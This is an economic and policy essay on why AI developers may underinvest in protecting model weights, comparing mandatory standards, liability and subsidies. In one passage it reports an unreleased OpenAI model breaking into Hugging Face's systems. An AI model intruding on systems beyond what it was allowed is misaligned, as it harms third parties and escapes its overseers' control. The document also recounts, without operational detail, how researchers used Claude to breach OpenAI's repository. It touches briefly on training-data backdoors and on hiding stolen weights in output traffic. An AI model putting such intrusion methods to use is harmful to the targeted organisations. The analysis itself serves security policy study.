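Suppose strong security costs an AI developer $3 a month per customer, and customers would pay $5 a month extra for it. They cannot tell which developers have it but believe half do, so they will pay any developer $2.50 extra. A secure developer then loses 50 cents on each customer, while an insecure one keeps the full $2.50. Secure developers cut back on security, customers notice that breaches are becoming more common, and soon nobody pays extra, even though strong security was worth more to customers than it cost.

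Developers can't publish a full account of their defences without helping attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many security details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In older industries, independent auditors draw extensively on non-public information, but even the best outside assessments of AI companies don't involve such auditors. The paper proposes audits with that access, graded by how much assurance they give. Fortune (2026) suggests that independent verification could become a trusted sign of quality, like a financial audit, but notes that most of the expertise is still inside the companies that need checking.

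A reliable certificate would help customers protect themselves. In the example, they would pay $5 because they care about their own conversations and business data. A developer could guard that information well and still leave its weights exposed. Suppose customers value protection of the weights at 10 cents a month, because a theft would mostly hurt other people. The developer could then charge only 10 cents a month for it, even if customers understood the developer's security perfectly. Trout's review of the economic literature reaches a similar conclusion, finding that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that injure a company's customers than those that injure third parties.

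Investors may soon learn more than customers do. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and raised the question of how their lawyers would describe the danger of a catastrophe in the offering documents. Shareholders have good reason to ask about thefts that would reduce the company's sales or lead to lawsuits, but much less reason to ask about losses to other people that the company would not have to cover. They also can never lose more than they paid for their shares.

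### Could the victims pay for protection themselves?

Some economists deny that an external loss shows a market failure. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado, 2012) relies on Ronald Coase's argument that people affected by an externality can often bargain their way to a good result. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops and a fence would cost less than the damage, the rancher will build the fence if the law makes him pay for the damage, and otherwise the farmer will pay for it. In a real case Dourado describes, economists cited beekeepers and apple growers as an example of market failure for twenty years, until one economist looked into it and found that growers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination.

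The same could happen in AI. The measure described earlier cost $20 million a year and saved the developer $10 million and other people $40 million. If all $40 million in savings went to one bank, the bank could contribute $15 million toward the cost. The developer would then gain $5 million and the bank $25 million, and no government would need to act.

Dourado argues that companies find other arrangements where bargaining is difficult. It was hard to charge ships for the light from a lighthouse, but harbour owners in seventeenth-century Britain built lighthouses anyway because they attracted more ships, which paid harbour fees. Google is in a similar position because it develops both AI models and the Chrome browser. If a thief used a stolen Google model to attack people through Chrome, Google's own business would suffer part of the damage.

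Coase also warned against assuming that whoever causes a harm should prevent it. Software makers might fix their flaws more cheaply than a developer could stop a determined government from stealing its model, and a regulator may not know which is cheaper. This is a serious objection to making developers responsible for preventing cyberattacks, especially as open-weight models will soon force software makers to fix the same flaws anyway. The objection is weaker for a biological weapon or a sabotaged power grid, because potential victims can do little on their own to protect themselves.

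In a shorter paper, *Is There a Market Failure In Cybersecurity?*, Dourado and Brito add that an externality does not matter if self-interest already produces enough security. A homeowner who plants a garden for pleasure needs no subsidy, even though the neighbours enjoy it too. They point out that companies were spending a growing share of their computing budgets on security because they had a lot to lose. Their argument can hold for security that a company buys all at once, such as the $1 billion isolated network in the worked model, but a company that can buy security a little at a time still buys less than would be best for the public.

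Coase's solution works only when there are few parties, their rights are clear and negotiating costs little, but the theft of a model could harm almost anyone. If the $40 million in the example were split evenly among 200 million people, each would stand to lose 20 cents a year. The developer would need $10 million from them to break even, or 5 cents each. All of them would gain from the deal, but each would gain more by letting the others pay, and collecting the money would cost more than 5 cents a person. They would also need a way to check that the developer kept its promise, and they might have to make a similar deal with every other developer whose model a thief could take instead.

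Some of the people at risk cannot negotiate. A speech on the risk of human extinction published by the Australian Treasury (2026) attributes underinvestment in prevention partly to losses that fall on future generations, who cannot pay anyone today. People in other countries could pay in principle, but they have no practical way to reach an agreement with an American developer. A government can act for its own public because it can collect the 5 cents through taxes and demand to inspect what the money buys. It must then decide whether to pay the developer for better security or require it.

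## What developers' security record shows

If the theory is right, developers should guard their models fairly well against criminals and competitors, who threaten their profits, and less well against capable states, which mostly threaten other people. What developers have promised and done since 2024 largely fits this prediction, but their record would look much the same if nobody could keep a capable state out at a reasonable price. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much security more spending would buy, as well as how much effort developers have made.

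### Promises and recommendations

Leading developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties precautions to a model's capabilities. It distinguishes between the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks every developer should take. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single security programme for the company's frontier models.

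| Developer and trigger | What the company plans to do itself | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Anthropic: a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
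| Anthropic: a model can automate the work of top research teams or greatly speed it up | Experimental security projects and monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |
| OpenAI: any frontier model | Encrypted weights, access only with several people's approval, staff screening, outside tests | Nothing in its security chapter, which names no RAND level or class of attacker |

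In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic judged its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". That month it also narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In 2024, Anthropic had planned measures that included giving staff only temporary access to the weights, planting fake weight files as bait for intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

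This is close to RAND's SL3, and it covers the attackers a company has commercial reasons to fear. Anthropic recommends SL4, which also covers states, but says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

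Anthropic has given two reasons for the change, and they have different implications for policy. The policy itself says that if one developer stopped to protect its models while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. A rule that bound every developer would solve that problem. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. If that is the real obstacle, developers need research and government help more than compulsion, because a rule cannot make them provide protection that nobody yet knows how to build.

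The policy also contains commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A company would make such a promise if it thought security was worth paying for only when its rivals paid for it too. This is weak evidence for the race argument, because a conditional promise requires nothing of Anthropic until the condition is met, and because Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its competitors.

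Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was doing enough to stop sophisticated state attackers. He wrote that some companies admitted this and were gradually working towards that goal, while others did not aspire to it. Since then, Anthropic has named the level of security it thinks dangerous models need, but it no longer makes its own progress conditional on reaching that level.

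OpenAI is also changing its promises. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said the company would not release a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a "Critical" model would need safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the document in August 2026, after it found that a coming model might be Critical for cyberattacks and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

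The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, since OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals carried on. But the Hugging Face incident was public and embarrassing, and companies have good commercial reasons to respond to such incidents. They have much less reason to delay a model over a theft they may never discover.

### One company's progress on its own goals

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. One project was a small imitation of the company's research systems under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company first planned to finish an inventory of the necessary parts and a preliminary cost analysis by May 15, 2026, then moved the date to September 30 to free staff for more ordinary security improvements. The company also doubted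 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

By October, Anthropic considered the goal broadly achieved. It had built prototype environments to test how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It had not focused on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work". The roadmap does not give the measured loss of productivity or the estimated cost.

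The delay in May shows that Anthropic had too few people to finish both the delayed work and its other security work on time. It assigned them to the improvements that stop the widest range of attackers, so the delay is not evidence that it neglected security. A developer concerned mainly with its own losses would make the same choice, but so would one that cared about everyone's losses and thought isolation would not work in time.

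A more troubling problem is that, on Anthropic's own timetable, systems that call for SL4 could arrive before it finishes a major hardening of its internal systems. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for that capability. Its target date for the hardening is July 1, 2027, though it expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive.

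Another project, by Anthropic, fits the theory less well. The company built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, so that it could tell if an attacker had swapped or altered a model after training. The theory predicts little commercial interest in detecting tampering that doesn't affect profits, yet Anthropic put the prototype into its working systems. The check would not catch a backdoor planted through the training data, because the altered behaviour would already be part of the approved weights.

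### The entry into OpenAI

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the small security company Hacktron AI, got into OpenAI's internal systems (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). They started on July 23 with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, and then took over OpenAI employees' accounts. One of these accounts had access to the private repository that holds OpenAI's source code. Hacktron said this took "less than 72 hours" from the initial discovery (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026).

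The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited sources who said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). The repository reportedly did not contain the weights (凤凰网, 2026, *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's article). The researchers say they never examined the source code. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change, which OpenAI did not accept, and then stopped. OpenAI's review found that someone had read a limited amount of information about the repository and changes to its code.

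OpenAI invites outsiders to look for flaws and promises not to pursue those who follow its rules. It confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' report, according to The Hacker News (2026), and on September 1 it paid them $6,500. The company said the payment covered the flaw on its own side, not the researchers' actions against the forum software.

This operation took three people three days, and it showed that some of OpenAI's algorithmic insights, which could be worth a great deal to a rival or a state, were within reach of a very small team. RAND's SL2 should stop one capable person working for several weeks, which is at least as much labour. The operation does not prove that OpenAI was below SL2, because RAND's levels measure the protection of weights, and nobody has shown that the researchers could have reached those. The researchers were also specialists using a leading AI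 model, which RAND's 2024 categories did not account for.

An intrusion can succeed because security is difficult rather than because the developer spent too little on it. OpenAI depends on many suppliers, and part of the weakness lay with the one that provided the forum. Deutscher reports that this supplier had not installed a fix that had been available for about a year. The weakness in OpenAI's own login system is better evidence of underinvestment, since three outsiders found it within days and OpenAI, with its budget, could surely have afforded to find it first. Still, OpenAI did not know in advance where to look, and searching everywhere costs far more than finding one flaw.

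Attackers' tools also improved during the operation. On the first day, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reserved for vetted security professionals failed to produce a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced one. A competitor's product had made OpenAI's defences easier to defeat, even though they were no weaker than the day before. Developers can raise one another's risk of theft by releasing better models, and a security budget that is adequate one month may be too small the next.

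The bounty is small compared with what a spy agency might pay for the same access. OpenAI's terms in 2024 offered $200 to $6,500 for an ordinary flaw, and eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the company later raised its maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000. The researchers therefore got 6.5 percent of the maximum. But a bounty only has to be large enough to persuade honest researchers to look for flaws and report them, as this one was, so it does not measure what a company expects to lose from a breach.

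After the two incidents, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a serious security audit had uncovered serious problems and that the company had fixed them. If OpenAI could have run the same audit a year earlier at the same cost, it was probably spending too little on security. But the company also learned more from the incidents about what current models can do, and a careful company spends more when it learns that the danger is greater.

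Evidence that a company ignored warnings would help show whether it underinvested in security. Digital Trends reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned in a memo that spies from countries such as China might be able to get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the memo was not the reason. Someone at OpenAI had therefore pointed out the danger years before the 2026 breach, but the warning does not establish what OpenAI could have done about it or how much that would have cost.

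### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

Developers take spies seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company's most advanced AI team works.

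A self-interested company would have reason to make these hires, even though they seem to contradict the prediction that developers will neglect threats from states. Screening staff and restricting access to offices also protect a company from competitors, who can recruit or bribe the same employees. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that people have tried to get jobs under false identities, and warns that both state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff. Former officials can also help a company win government contracts, which is another reason to hire them.

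A list of prominent recruits doesn't show how much a company spends on security, and neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's chapter on security includes a budget. The best staffing figures are old. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalls being one of the two part-time people who made up Anthropic's security team in 2022, and says the team had grown to a few dozen by February 2024, with plans to double soon.

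If Anthropic's security team had 36 people in 2024 and each cost $500,000 a year, a generous assumption, the team cost $18 million that year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. This comparison leaves out equipment, contractors and the security that cloud companies provide, and the figures are too old to describe Anthropic now.

Ladish's informed guess in 2024 was that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He thought commercial incentives might take them to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to take any to SL5. The published frameworks of 2026 are consistent with this forecast but do not confirm it, because a framework describes a company's plans, not how well its defences would withstand a real attack.

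### What SL5 would require

Much more is now public about what the highest level of security would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. Security staff from the leading developers helped to write it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

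The draft would confine all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connection. Within this network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code the company had tested and approved could run there, so researchers could not write and try out programs directly on the machines that hold the weights. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and transfers too large for this limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

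The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would normally have no windows, and shielding would prevent anyone outside from picking up the machines' electromagnetic signals. Two people with the company's highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The company would rescreen everyone with that clearance every 13 months, and restrictions on them would continue after they left.

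Some security requirements would change how developers train models. Many large training runs could use several data centres at once, with huge amounts of data moving between them. Thiergart and colleagues say their limits on data transfers may make such training infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is for each site to train separately and exchange its results once a day on physical media. If that fails, a developer would have to fit each training run into a single site or accept weaker security.

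Other requirements are beyond any developer's control. Current AI chips lack some of the protections in the draft, and chip makers need years to design them in. Private companies cannot investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can. All incoming data would have to pass a check for hidden attacks, but nobody knows how to make such checks reliable against a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues list employee vetting and hidden attacks among their open questions, along with whether any long-distance connection between enclaves can be safe from a state.

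Developers therefore cannot reach SL5 quickly, however much they spend. The task force wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A developer that waits until the danger is obvious will be years late in ordering the chips and buildings it needs. This strengthens the case for spending early, but even a very large budget in 2026 would not protect the models of 2027 from the most capable states.

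A developer that spends early pays for an option it may never use. Each developer may also wait for others to fund better chips, since every company that buys the chips would benefit.

### The cost in money and time

The draft standard does not estimate costs. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's total budget, but said the estimate was not well calibrated. For OpenAI, a third would be about $1.7 billion based on the $5 billion it spent on computing for research in 2024, or nearly $17 billion based on its computing commitments for 2026. The lower figure may be more accurate, because although some security costs, such as special chips, grow with the amount of computing, others, such as vetting and network design, need not.

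In the worked model, an isolated network that cut the risk of theft by a state from 50 percent to 10 percent saved the developer $1.6 billion and society as a whole $40 billion. At either of Ladish's prices, the network would cost more than it saved the developer, though only slightly more at the lower price, and less than it saved society. This conclusion depends on invented losses and on the network working as well as the example assumes. If it cut the risk only to 45 percent, it would save society $5 billion, which is more than the lower price but less than the higher one.

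Security measures could hurt a developer more through delay than through spending on equipment. Brundage says their main drawback is that they slow people down. Restricting access to the weights limits what some employees can contribute, and keeping methods secret between teams leaves fewer people to spot mistakes. A measure that slowed research by half, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be "simply untenable" for the company, but Brundage adds that most measures have a much smaller effect.

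Suppose a developer normally needs six months to build each model. If security slows the work by 10 percent, the next model will be about 20 days late. In the earlier example, where exclusivity was worth $300 million a month for five months, that delay costs $200 million. If the work stays slower and competitors keep their pace, the delays add up, and the eighth model will arrive after competitors have caught up. If security slows the work by half, the next model will be six months late, and the developer will lose the whole $1.5 billion.

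Measuring how much SL5 slows work would do much to settle whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Anthropic's prototype was meant to measure this. A public result would be more useful than further guesses, although a small prototype may miss problems that appear only when thousands of people depend on the system.

### Whether anyone can stop a state

Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for people who think developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. If they are right, the third premise fails for sophisticated states, the attackers that developers themselves have the least incentive to defend against.

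The historical record supports their view. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, in part by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to other companies. They also stole 22 million records related to American security clearances. In both cases, the secrets belonged to a government that had every reason to protect them, so an externality can't explain the failures. Brundage mentions the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had guarded closely. That attack reportedly cost about $1 billion.

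AI companies are in some ways harder to protect than these targets. They use software and equipment from many suppliers and change their systems constantly. Brundage thinks requiring a government security clearance for everyone at a leading developer would be unworkable, because too many essential staff are not American citizens. Strict secrecy could also destroy the lead it was supposed to protect, since research depends on people talking to one another.

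Brundage accepts most of this but argues that developers don't have to protect everything. Algorithmic secrets may be too costly to guard, but weights are far bulkier and few people need direct access to them. A developer could keep the weights in a data centre whose cables carry only limited amounts of certain kinds of questions and answers. Brundage has "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible".

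Such a limit would suit a model that only the company's own staff use. At one megabyte per second, the rate in RAND's example, an enclave could send out about 86 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly 22 billion tokens of uncompressed text. That is more than four million tokens each for 5,000 employees, but only about 80 words each for 200 million customers. A popular public service would therefore need much more capacity, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the extra traffic. A check like Anthropic's, which tests whether answers really come from the model, might detect this.

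The method works best for unreleased models, which are also the ones whose theft would do the most lasting harm. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over much of the research, because thousands of them working at once might produce far more text than human employees request.

Brundage cites two security successes. Nobody has used a stolen nuclear weapon against a city, and companies routinely protect the most valuable internet encryption keys even though billions of people depend on them every day. Keys are the closer comparison, because a key, like a model, is information that a thief could copy. But a key is small and does one simple job inside a sealed device, while a model runs on thousands of chips and has to answer unpredictable requests. The examples show that strong security is compatible with everyday use, though not necessarily for a frontier model.

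Imperfect security can also be useful. In Ladish's view, advanced states can break into almost any target, but each attempt is expensive and may expose methods that took millions of dollars to develop, so they have to choose their targets. Brundage wants stealing a model to be much more expensive than building one. That standard is demanding, because SL5 assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, and a leading developer now spends several times as much on research. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips might pay even more, because it could not build the model itself at any price. But a state that could lawfully match the model within months would have little reason to spend $1 billion stealing it.

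Protecting only the weights would leave large gaps. The researchers who entered OpenAI reached a store of algorithmic secrets, which Brundage's plan would mostly leave to ordinary security. The plan would also do little about a backdoor that arrives in the training data. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research, training data and models' answers as well as weights, and much of the disruption their draft would cause comes from this wider aim. They let a developer choose a smaller set of building requirements if it is concerned only about theft of weights and encryption keys.

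The costs may also fall with experience. Brundage draws an analogy to single sign-on, which made work both safer and easier by letting employees use one login for many programs. The main candidates for similar progress in AI are chips that keep a model encrypted except while they are using it, and well-tested software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. A company that developed either would have little commercial reason to share it with rivals, so Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for some of the research and companies to publish what they learn.

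## The case for mandatory standards, and its rivals

Even if developers spend too little on security, a government still needs a policy that raises spending and does more good than harm. The most direct option is a mandatory security standard, which legally requires developers to reach a set level of protection and is enforced through checks and penalties. A government could also make developers pay for the damage after a theft, cover part of their security costs, share intelligence about attackers, refuse to buy from companies with careless security, or build secure facilities itself.

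### Matching the remedy to the failure

Developers can underinvest for several reasons, and each remedy deals with only some of them.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | Disregard for outsiders' losses; races; careless companies that expose others | The regulator has to know what level to require |
| Liability, or a fine after a breach | Disregard for outsiders' losses | Many thefts stay secret, and the damage can exceed what the company owns |
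| Subsidy | Disregard for outsiders' losses, especially when security comes as one large purchase | Taxpayers also pay for security the company would have bought anyway |
| Shared threat intelligence | Mistakes about the danger | A well-informed company still ignores other people's losses |
| Conditions on government contracts | Disregard for the government's own losses as a customer | A developer can turn the contract down |
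| Facilities built by the state | Lack of security that no single company can develop or afford | Developers may not use them |

In the two-developer race described earlier, each company earned $3 billion a year more by being lax about security, whatever its rival did. Better intelligence about attackers would not change their behavior, because neither company was mistaken about the danger. A subsidy would work, but the government would have to pay each developer more than $3 billion a year. A standard binding both companies would cost the government only the price of inspections. Racing is therefore the easiest failure for a standard to correct, provided it covers every company in the race.

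Subsidies are also an expensive way to make a company consider other people's losses. In the worked model, a developer facing criminals spends $347 million on security, while the best amount for society is $2.14 billion. If the government refunded half of the developer's security spending, the developer would spend about $532 million, and the government would pay $266 million to get $185 million of extra security. To raise spending to $2.14 billion, the government would have to refund 96 percent, because the developer bears only 4 percent of the loss from a theft.

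Grants suit large single purchases better. A grant of a little over $1.4 billion would be enough for the $3 billion isolated network in the earlier example. But if the state kept the copy secret, so the developer lost only $100 million instead of $4 billion, the network would save the developer $40 million, and the grant would have to cover almost the whole price.

### Standards compared with liability

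Economists often prefer standards to liability when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns, because a court cannot collect more than that. A regulator only has to make breaking the rule cost more than following it. Suppose a developer saves $200 million by ignoring a security rule, and inspectors catch half of the companies that do so. A fine of slightly more than $400 million is then enough to deter the developer, even if a theft could do $5 trillion of damage. A large developer can pay such a fine, and the regulator can impose it before any theft happens.

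Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, whether companies or the government know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. When the thief is a capable state, the limits on what companies can pay and the difficulty of suing them both favour a standard. Running costs usually favour liability, since courts act only after harm while inspectors have to check everyone. But so few companies build frontier models that inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible losses.

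It is less clear who knows more about the risk. A developer knows its own systems best, an intelligence agency knows more about what foreign spies can do, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a theft would harm the public. To set a standard at the best level, a regulator needs to know how likely a theft is now, how far extra security would lower that likelihood, how much total harm a theft would do, and how much the security would cost and delay research. A court that made developers pay for all the harm they caused would need to know only the size of the loss, which it could measure afterwards.

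In the worked model, a regulator could set the required spending quite wrong and still help. Against criminals, a rule requiring half or twice the level of spending that is best for society would raise the total expected cost about $1 billion above the minimum, compared with about $7 billion if there were no rule. A rule would be worse than none only if it required more than about $11 billion of spending.

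A mistake about how well defences work is more dangerous. Suppose the regulator believes that $10 billion would halve the risk of theft by a state, and therefore requires $12.4 billion of spending. If halving the risk actually takes $100 billion, the rule lowers the state's chance of success only from 50 percent to about 44.5 percent, and costs society nearly $7 billion more than it saves. A regulator therefore needs good evidence about how well defences against states work before requiring them, though a rough estimate may be enough for defences against criminals.

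Combining standards with liability can offset some of the weaknesses of each. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) generally favours using both, because the regulator knows too little about the risk to rely on a standard alone, and liability alone fails when some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. A regulator that cannot tell which developer poses the greatest risk can set a moderate standard for all of them, and the threat of damages gives the riskiest ones a reason to do more.

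### RAND's four approaches

Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and on a review of how security rules work in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The table shows how it rates four possible approaches for AI.

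| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments based mainly on how much legal power each approach has and how many companies it would cover. Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is more moderate.

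The strictest approach would need a new law and a regulator within the Department of Commerce. It would sort models into three tiers by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers in the top tier, above 10²⁶ operations, would have to submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo regular audits. Government hackers would test their defences, and the law would protect employees who reported violations.

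Some requirements would prescribe a particular measure, and others would require a result, such as preventing sophisticated states from copying or altering the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the prescribed measures could match roughly SL3 and the required results SL3 and SL4, so their "high" rating does not mean SL5.

The penalties in their example look too small to change the behaviour of a frontier developer. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a limit of perhaps 2 percent of yearly revenue. A developer that refused to build the $3 billion network would save $1.4 billion, even after counting its own higher risk of theft. The fines would take about nine months to reach that amount, and would never reach it if the developer's yearly revenue were below $70 billion, because of the limit. The regulator's power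 to halt training or the release of a model would be a stronger threat, since in an earlier example each month of delay cost a developer $300 million.

Under the second approach in the table, the government would buy AI services only from developers it had approved, and the security required would depend on the data involved. Models handling Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which no developer could meet when RAND defined it in 2024. Federal agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services. According to Mitch and colleagues, this lets the developers serve the government without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where they build the models. To protect the weights, a contract condition would have to cover those systems.

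An industry body would have weaker powers. Companies could choose whether to join, and the body could publish violations or withdraw a certificate but could not stop a company from operating. Mitch and colleagues expect it to set lenient requirements so that companies join. They also see an advantage in having rules written by people who know which measures are cheap and effective. Such knowledge matters at SL4 and SL5, where even RAND's specialists could not agree on what works.

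Under self-regulation, the government would offer help that companies could accept or refuse. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found that several, including limits on how fast a model can send out answers, had no formal standard. Government experts could help write the missing standards. Government hackers could also test developers' defences for longer than most private firms do. The federal cyber defence agency CISA once spent eight months attacking another agency's systems, while private tests usually last two or three. But CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

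Shared intelligence would be useful only if it affected decisions. People told the RAND team that government warnings were often irrelevant or came through too many agencies. One complained of too much technical detail that companies could find themselves, and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to invest.

### What earlier rules achieved

The history of the American electricity grid is the best evidence in the RAND study against relying on voluntary rules. In 1965 a blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry then set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully comply, and the body itself asked Congress for the authority to enforce the standards. Congress granted it in 2005, after further blackouts, including one in 2003 that was the largest in the grid's history.

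Electricity companies depend on one another, so a careless company could harm careful ones. AI developers have a similar interest in the security of shared suppliers and research methods, but less in the security of one another's weights. Blackouts are also impossible to hide. It took four decades and several public failures to make the grid's standards compulsory, and the secret theft of a model would put no such pressure on Congress.

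Legal authority has not always lasted or kept up with new threats. Congress let the security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it. Government auditors had found in 2020 that the programme's cybersecurity guidance was more than ten years old. Guidance that old would be of little use in AI, where a free equivalent of a leading model appears within months.

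Other programmes had too few inspectors. HIPAA, the law that protects American medical records, covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its enforcement office lost 30 percent of its investigators, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point it had only 60 investigators, or one for about 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved.

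Security checks that companies ran or paid for were often unreliable. The card payment industry requires businesses to scan their networks for known weaknesses, but independent tests found that some scanners missed these weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates. The Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multi-factor authentication. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors. When the health department began checking HIPAA compliance without waiting for complaints, it found that many organisations lacked basic protections.

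A regulator of frontier AI would avoid some of these problems. It would oversee only a handful of companies, so 60 investigators would be a large staff, and it could keep inspectors at each company. It would have more trouble finding qualified people, because the leading developers employ many of the experts and can pay far more than a government.

Most of this evidence concerns whether companies followed the rules, which is easier to observe than whether the rules stopped attacks. Mitch and colleagues found so little public data on security that they "were unable to draw firm conclusions" about which regime protects best. The evidence supports independent checks and stable funding, but it does not establish that a mandatory standard would stop a capable state from obtaining a model's weights, since most of these programmes had more modest aims.

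### Government-built security

Since nobody can yet provide SL5, Nevo wants the American government to develop the tools for it over two to three years, without deciding in advance who must use them. Nevo calls the aim "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly if a model turns out to be strategically important. The government could later require developers to use the tools, pay them to do so, or leave the choice to them.

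The programme would begin with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether the government could convert an existing site. The Defense or Energy Department would then oversee small pilot facilities. The pilots would run finished models but not train large new ones. They could serve government clients and take in a model if its developer learned only after training that it was dangerous. If the pilots succeeded, the government would pay tens of billions of dollars for full-scale centres, which it would own and run with private partners, much as it does its national nuclear research laboratories.

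Other parts of the programme would help developers secure their own facilities. Government researchers would work on tamper-resistant chips and on ways to prove mathematically that software has no flaws of a given kind. Every three months, teams led by the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems to test their defences. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords, methods a commercial tester could not match.

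This approach fits the technical part of the problem well. It would pay for the better chips that each developer might otherwise wait for others to fund, and only a government has the intelligence needed to imitate a hostile state. The worked model suggests that the benefits could also justify the cost. If a $30 billion facility cut the risk of theft by a state from 50 percent to 10 percent, it would save society $40 billion on average for a single model, and it could protect later models too. If it cut the risk only to 25 percent, it would save $25 billion, so it would have to protect more than one model to justify its cost. The pilots would help show which case is more realistic before the government spent most of the money.

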